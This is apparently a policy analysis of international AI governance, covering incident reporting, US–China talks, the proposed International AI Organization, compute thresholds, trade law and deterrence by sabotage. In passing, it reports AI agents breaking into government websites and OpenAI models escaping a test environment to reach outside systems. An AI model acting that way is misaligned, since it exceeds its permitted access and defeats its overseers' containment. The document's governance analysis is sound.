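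There is some evidence that OpenAI's behaviour changed. When another agent hacked a New South Wales government site, the company alerted the state within 48 hours. But Australia still depends on OpenAI to detect and report incidents, and every promise the company made is voluntary. Australia was also dealing with a company from a close ally, and it had the help of a parliamentary inquiry and worldwide press attention. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and few of them can expect a visit from its chief strategy officer.

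The EU's code of practice sets a firmer deadline. Signatories should send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the rule had applied here, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August at the latest. It is uncertain whether the rule would have covered a breach of this size, or an internal model that OpenAI had not put on the market. Even if it had, the report would have gone to Brussels, and the code did not guarantee that the Australian government would be told.

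### American threats against foreign rules

The United States also uses its leverage to discourage other governments from regulating. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory toward American technology companies. Canada had already dropped a tax on large digital companies that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In December 2025 the State Department barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms.

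These disputes concerned taxes and online platforms, but a government that fined an American AI developer could expect similar treatment. The threat over chips is especially serious for countries that want to build AI industries. A supplier can use the same leverage to make buyers guard their chips or abandon a safety law.

It is hard to tell how far the threats have weakened AI rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone parts of the AI Act on high-risk uses, but European companies had lobbied for a delay and the technical standards were not ready. The Commission did not propose to delay its own powers over general-purpose models. Canada's decision to drop its tax is clearer evidence of the threats' effect, because it came immediately after a specific threat.

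On 19 November 2026 Trump applied the same attitude to international rules. "So we oppose any form of globalist regulation", he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, adding that his government would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls that same day, so his objection is evidently to rules that bind American developers. He threatened no penalty, but his administration had threatened states over the Net-Zero Framework for shipping, and supporters of an AI institution have to consider that it might do so again.

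### The US–China incident channel

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the American government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using its official term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November.

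On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the United States and China to exchange methods of testing models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was operational. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI. Press reports of the meeting give no date for opening the channel, and neither side has yet shown that it works, so it is best regarded as an agreement in principle.

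The United States and China each have their own reasons for wanting a dialogue. Bessent said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, for example, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead also makes him freer to talk.

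In September the head of China's spy agency warned that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic could help attackers exploit weaknesses in the country's critical infrastructure. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China also wants stable relations with Trump to slow the growth of American chip controls, so its interest in the dialogue may be partly about trade.

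Neither side trusts the other enough for much more. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any commitments. A social media account linked to Chinese state media replied, in effect, that the United States should first show that safety rules work on its own companies.

A channel needs much less trust than a treaty, because it only carries information and commits neither government to stop or punish anything. But the two sides must still agree on which incidents to report, and each needs a way to learn of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires this. China has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies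 and has no specialised AI safety institute with a clear mandate. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health portal instead of an Australian one, Washington would probably have had nothing to send through the channel until the company chose to disclose the break-in, which took almost twelve weeks in the Medicare case.

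## Proposals for an AI regime enforced by states

The US–China incident channel would at best let one government learn what had gone wrong in the other's country. Researchers have also designed regimes in which governments would have to act on such news. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) sets out the fullest plan for doing this through trade. Its proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) borrows from ICAO, the IMO and FATF, and would cover only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

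### Certifying governments

The IAIO would write minimum standards and certify the jurisdictions that meet them, not individual companies or models. To qualify, a government would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that the standards could require:

- Developers would need one to train and release any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. They would describe the data and hardware to the regulator in advance, and they or an outside tester would assess the risks.
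- Companies that use large amounts of computing power for training would need a licence of their own, which would depend on good security and past compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for the chips they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations. The leading developers passed that level years ago, so the licences would also cover many models well behind the frontier.

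Certifying governments instead of companies would keep foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories. An international team that studied how OpenAI trains its models could take the methods home, so the United States would be unlikely to let one in. American officials would instead inspect American companies, and the IAIO would check the officials. A small country without a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The drawback is that auditors who examine a regulator's laws and procedures can miss a fault in the product, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

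Member states would enforce the standards by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export chips and models to those jurisdictions. In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write these bans into its own law before the International AI Organization (IAIO) will certify it.

### Reversing the free-rider problem

In the enforcement model described earlier, each of ten states gained 3 when any state punished a violator but lost 5 if it did the punishing itself, so none acted. Suppose a state that fails to apply the ban now loses its own certificate, and with it trade worth 20. It will then apply the ban, because doing so leaves it 2 worse off, while refusing leaves it 17 worse off even if the other nine punish the violator.

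Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual collective-action problem. The bans would take effect by default, and governments that wanted to avoid them would have to organise a change in the rules. They add that similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

The argument assumes that the other members would decertify a state for failing to enforce. They probably would if the state were small and acted alone. If several large members stopped enforcing together, the rest would have to cut off much of their own trade to punish them. The Basel Committee's strongest members delayed their capital rules in a similar way, and nobody excluded their banks.

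Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's exit could start a cascade that reduced the agreement to its weaker, voluntary form or ended it. They think a small number of markets are big enough to cause this.

The bans themselves could cause the cascade. Suppose a member's AI trade is worth 12 with the United States and 8 with everyone else. While the United States is a member, membership protects all 20. If the United States leaves and loses its certificate, a member that stays must give up the 12, while one that also leaves gives up only the 8. The member therefore leaves, which makes staying less valuable for those that remain.

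### A country loses its certificate

Veldia, an invented country, has one successful AI developer and a large electronics industry. The developer earns $1 billion a year, $700 million of it from IAIO members. The electronics companies use the developer's model to write software for their products and sell $40 billion of goods a year to IAIO members. Trager and colleagues do not specify a procedure for withdrawing certification, so this example uses FATF's one-year grace period.

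1. Auditors find that Veldia's regulator licensed a new model without any safety tests, and that two large data centres do not report who their customers are.
2. Veldia gets a year to correct this. Its ministers fear that stricter rules will drive the developer abroad, and they do little.
3. The IAIO withdraws Veldia's certificate. Cloud companies and app stores in member states drop the developer's model because their own laws now forbid them to sell it.
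4. Chip makers refuse new orders from Veldia. The chips already there keep working, so this penalty grows slowly as they age.
5. The electronics companies must show foreign customs officials that their products contain no software written with the local model. They might switch to a foreign one, but members may also have stopped exporting models to Veldia.

If proper testing costs Veldia $300 million a year, the developer's lost sales alone are more than twice that. The electronics companies would probably put more pressure on the government than the developer would, although, like Thailand's airlines in 2015, they did nothing to cause the problem. They would push less if members still let them use foreign models, because switching would be cheaper than lobbying for a new law.

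### Finding a breach

Veldia's auditors found its untested model, but the threat deters little if auditors usually miss such breaches. Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies on this. The treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

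Inspectors would have to visit the chips, because methods for checking them remotely are at an early stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to chips that would act as a trusted third party and let a state prove it was keeping to a limit without revealing its models. Chips already in use do not have these mechanisms.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that treaty inspectors need different tools than a domestic regulator does. A regulator can order a company to open its records, but treaty inspectors may face a government that is helping the company hide them. The IAIO would rely mostly on domestic regulators, so it could manage with simpler tools as long as its members were honest.

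Better algorithms will make training runs harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 37 in three years and 12 in four, and 12 is below even MIRI's limit. If the IAIO kept lowering its thresholds, it would soon be licensing ordinary businesses.

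Some dangerous mistakes also happen inside companies that any regulator would license. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) blames the poor isolation and OpenAI's decision to reduce the models' safeguards. It argues that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how they deploy them. An international auditor would not have found the faulty test environment by reviewing American law.

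### Keeping out software

A government can within days cut off access to a model that runs on its developer's computers, but doing so can badly harm people who were not the target. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

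Open-weight models are much harder to keep out, because anyone can copy them. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits per weight, the model fits in the memory of about 18 H100s, which a medium-sized company could afford.

British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open model, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times with their usual safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

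An import ban would still influence companies that sell products openly, since they have auditors and something to lose. It would do little against a criminal who has downloaded the weights. Even if its maker is honest, a finished car does not show which model helped write its braking software. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to certified timber, which auditors trace through every owner from the forest to the shop. They accept that export controls would have to change to cope with software. Tracing would be practical for AI services and products with a built-in model, but hardly for everything designed with a model's help.

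### What the enforcing states control

Chips give the enforcing states more leverage than import bans do, at least over countries such as Veldia. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. The cost of training a leading model also grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so few other countries can expect to catch up alone. A middle-sized state that lost access to American chips could turn only to China, which might not supply what it wanted.

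This leverage would belong mainly to the United States, because the IAIO's members could not deny American chips to anyone if Washington disagreed. Governments that remember the June order may hesitate to join a regime that makes them more dependent on American permission.

Leverage over the two leading powers, the United States and China, is much weaker. The other members could deny them customers, and the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines are valuable to both countries' industries. But the members would lose access to the best models, as the EU would if it excluded the leading developers.

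### Getting the leading powers to join

Trager and colleagues offer the leading powers several reasons to submit to the rules. Their companies would face one set of minimum standards abroad, their secrets would stay with their own regulators, and the IAIO's board could reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology. They also note that companies which already face strict rules at home tend to want the same rules for their foreign rivals, which is thought to be one reason American industry supported the Montreal Protocol.

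That incentive depends on strict rules at home. For now, the United States opposes international AI regulation, and China has its own AI organisation. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the regime and let others join later. If the founders included neither the United States nor China, the bans would cut them off from nearly all the leading developers. They could exempt the two powers and apply the bans only to countries like Veldia, but those countries train few of the most dangerous models.

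This condition is the furthest from being met of those the plan depends on. It could also change faster than the others, because a new American law would give American companies a reason to want foreign companies held to the same rules.

### Punishing in time

Veldia's one-year grace period would suit a weak regulator, but a developer can train and release several models in that time. Trager and colleagues expect domestic regulators to react quickly to breaches by companies, which leaves a gap when the regulator itself is at fault. The MIRI draft sets much shorter deadlines, requiring a state accused of a breach to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

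Even a fast penalty cannot undo the release of model weights once thousands of people have copied them. The threat of losing certification could prevent the release if the government and its developers take it seriously beforehand. Deterrence that fails one time in ten would still be useful against discrimination by AI systems or carelessly run data centres, but it would not be good enough for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

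### Whether trade law allows the bans

WTO rules normally forbid countries from banning imports or treating one member's goods worse than another's. Article XX of GATT, the agreement on trade in goods, allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as the country does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protecting its own industry. The agreement on services, which would cover many AI models that people use online, has a similar exception.

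To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think bans based on international standards would probably pass this test if they reduced the risks from AI. They also say it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all.

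The closest precedent is the Shrimp-Turtle case. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could fall under Article XX's exception for conserving natural resources, but it ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. American officials had negotiated seriously with only some countries, and had given some countries three years to adapt and others four months. They had also required countries to adopt essentially the American programme, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country. The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and made real efforts to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised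 ban.

The ruling helps the IAIO because it allows a country to make imports depend on a foreign government's policy. It also exposes a weakness in certifying only jurisdictions. A developer in Veldia whose model had passed every test would be in the same position as the boats with turtle-safe nets. Members could protect themselves by admitting individual companies that submit to outside testing, but Veldia's best companies would then have less reason to press their government for reform.

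International standards could also strengthen the case. Under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should base product rules on relevant international standards, and judges presume that rules which follow them for purposes such as safety create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. But in a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that standards count as international only if the body that sets them is open to all WTO members. If countries could at first join the IAIO only by invitation, its standards would probably not qualify. The agreement also covers only goods, so it would not help with models offered as an online service.

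Trager and colleagues also point to the exceptions for "essential security interests". The main one applies in wartime or another emergency in international relations, so a routine safety rule would rarely qualify. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that judges may review whether a government has used this exception properly, but the United States rejects the panel's reading.

A country that loses a WTO case can now appeal to an Appellate Body with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force. TWN, the news service of the non-profit Third World Network, reports that in 2026 members failed for the 96th time to start filling the vacancies. American officials doubted that even a reformed system would be viable. A ministerial conference on reform in Yaoundé in March also failed, according to *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (Spisak, 2026).

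Some WTO members, including the EU, China, Britain and Malaysia, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. Their ministers called a reformed system for all members their priority in a statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years, which makes this arrangement more important. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes how panels still treat the Appellate Body's old rulings as authoritative.

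Malaysia could therefore pursue a case against an unfair EU ban to a final decision. The United States is outside the arrangement and would be more likely to respond to a ban on its models with tariffs. Trade law would do more to protect middle-sized countries from the IAIO's members than those members from American retaliation.

### A treaty body or the Security Council

In 2018 the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an intergovernmental body that they also called the International AI Organization. They expected it to begin as a forum for discussion and standard-setting. A stronger version would be a treaty body that could send its own inspectors and punish violations without waiting for member states to act.

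The main objection is that governments with leading developers would refuse to give an outside body so much access and authority. Supporters can reply that EU members let the European Commission fine AI developers, and that most countries accept international chemical weapons inspectors. But the Commission's power depends on decades of shared law and courts, and the chemical weapons body can impose only mild penalties itself. Both examples suggest that international inspectors are more achievable than an international body that could punish the United States or China.

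An AI agency could instead refer violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does. The Council's resolutions can bind every UN member, including states that never joined the AI agency. Trager and colleagues object that referral is highly politicised and too slow for AI. They also note that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only states without nuclear weapons. A similar arrangement for AI would leave out the countries that most need inspecting, and both leading AI powers could veto any penalty against themselves.

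Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, so the Council might also act against a smaller state, or a group within one, that alarmed both Washington and Beijing. Referral is therefore a reasonable addition to another regime, but a poor way to restrain the leading powers.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft treaty would ban the training runs that the IAIO would license. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. Their treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also ban some research into better algorithms, because better algorithms would let developers get around the limit. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global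 compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Violators could face sanctions, orders to give up chips and, as a last resort, "Protective Actions" such as sabotage or air strikes. A state that attacked would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

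One objection is that neither power wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to act. That argument would be strong for anyone who accepted the estimate, but neither government has shown any sign of accepting it.

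Even if the United States and China both sign the treaty, each could block inspections of its own sites, because the council must approve every inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues partly address this by giving both countries their own intelligence-gathering role and letting any party take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval. The council would review an attack afterwards. Enforcement between the two strongest members would therefore ultimately depend on threats of sabotage and force, which countries outside the treaty would also face without having agreed to them.

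### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that such threats could restrain the great powers without a treaty, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a country were close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to fear it whether or not the builder kept control of it. They would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and the builder, expecting this, would hold back. Rivals could use measures ranging from secret sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

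MAIM needs no vote, common standard or trust, and its free-rider problem is small because each state would act to protect itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the most serious objection. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and a balance that depended on it would be dangerously unstable. Defenders of MAIM can reply that strikes are meant as a last resort, and that the threat may make governments restrain their own developers so that nobody has to attack. This reply is more convincing while sabotage short of missile strikes still works.

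*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. These conditions conflict, because a government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its most important projects. Iran has kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium since its nuclear sites were bombed, and AI weights are far easier to move than uranium and can be copied.
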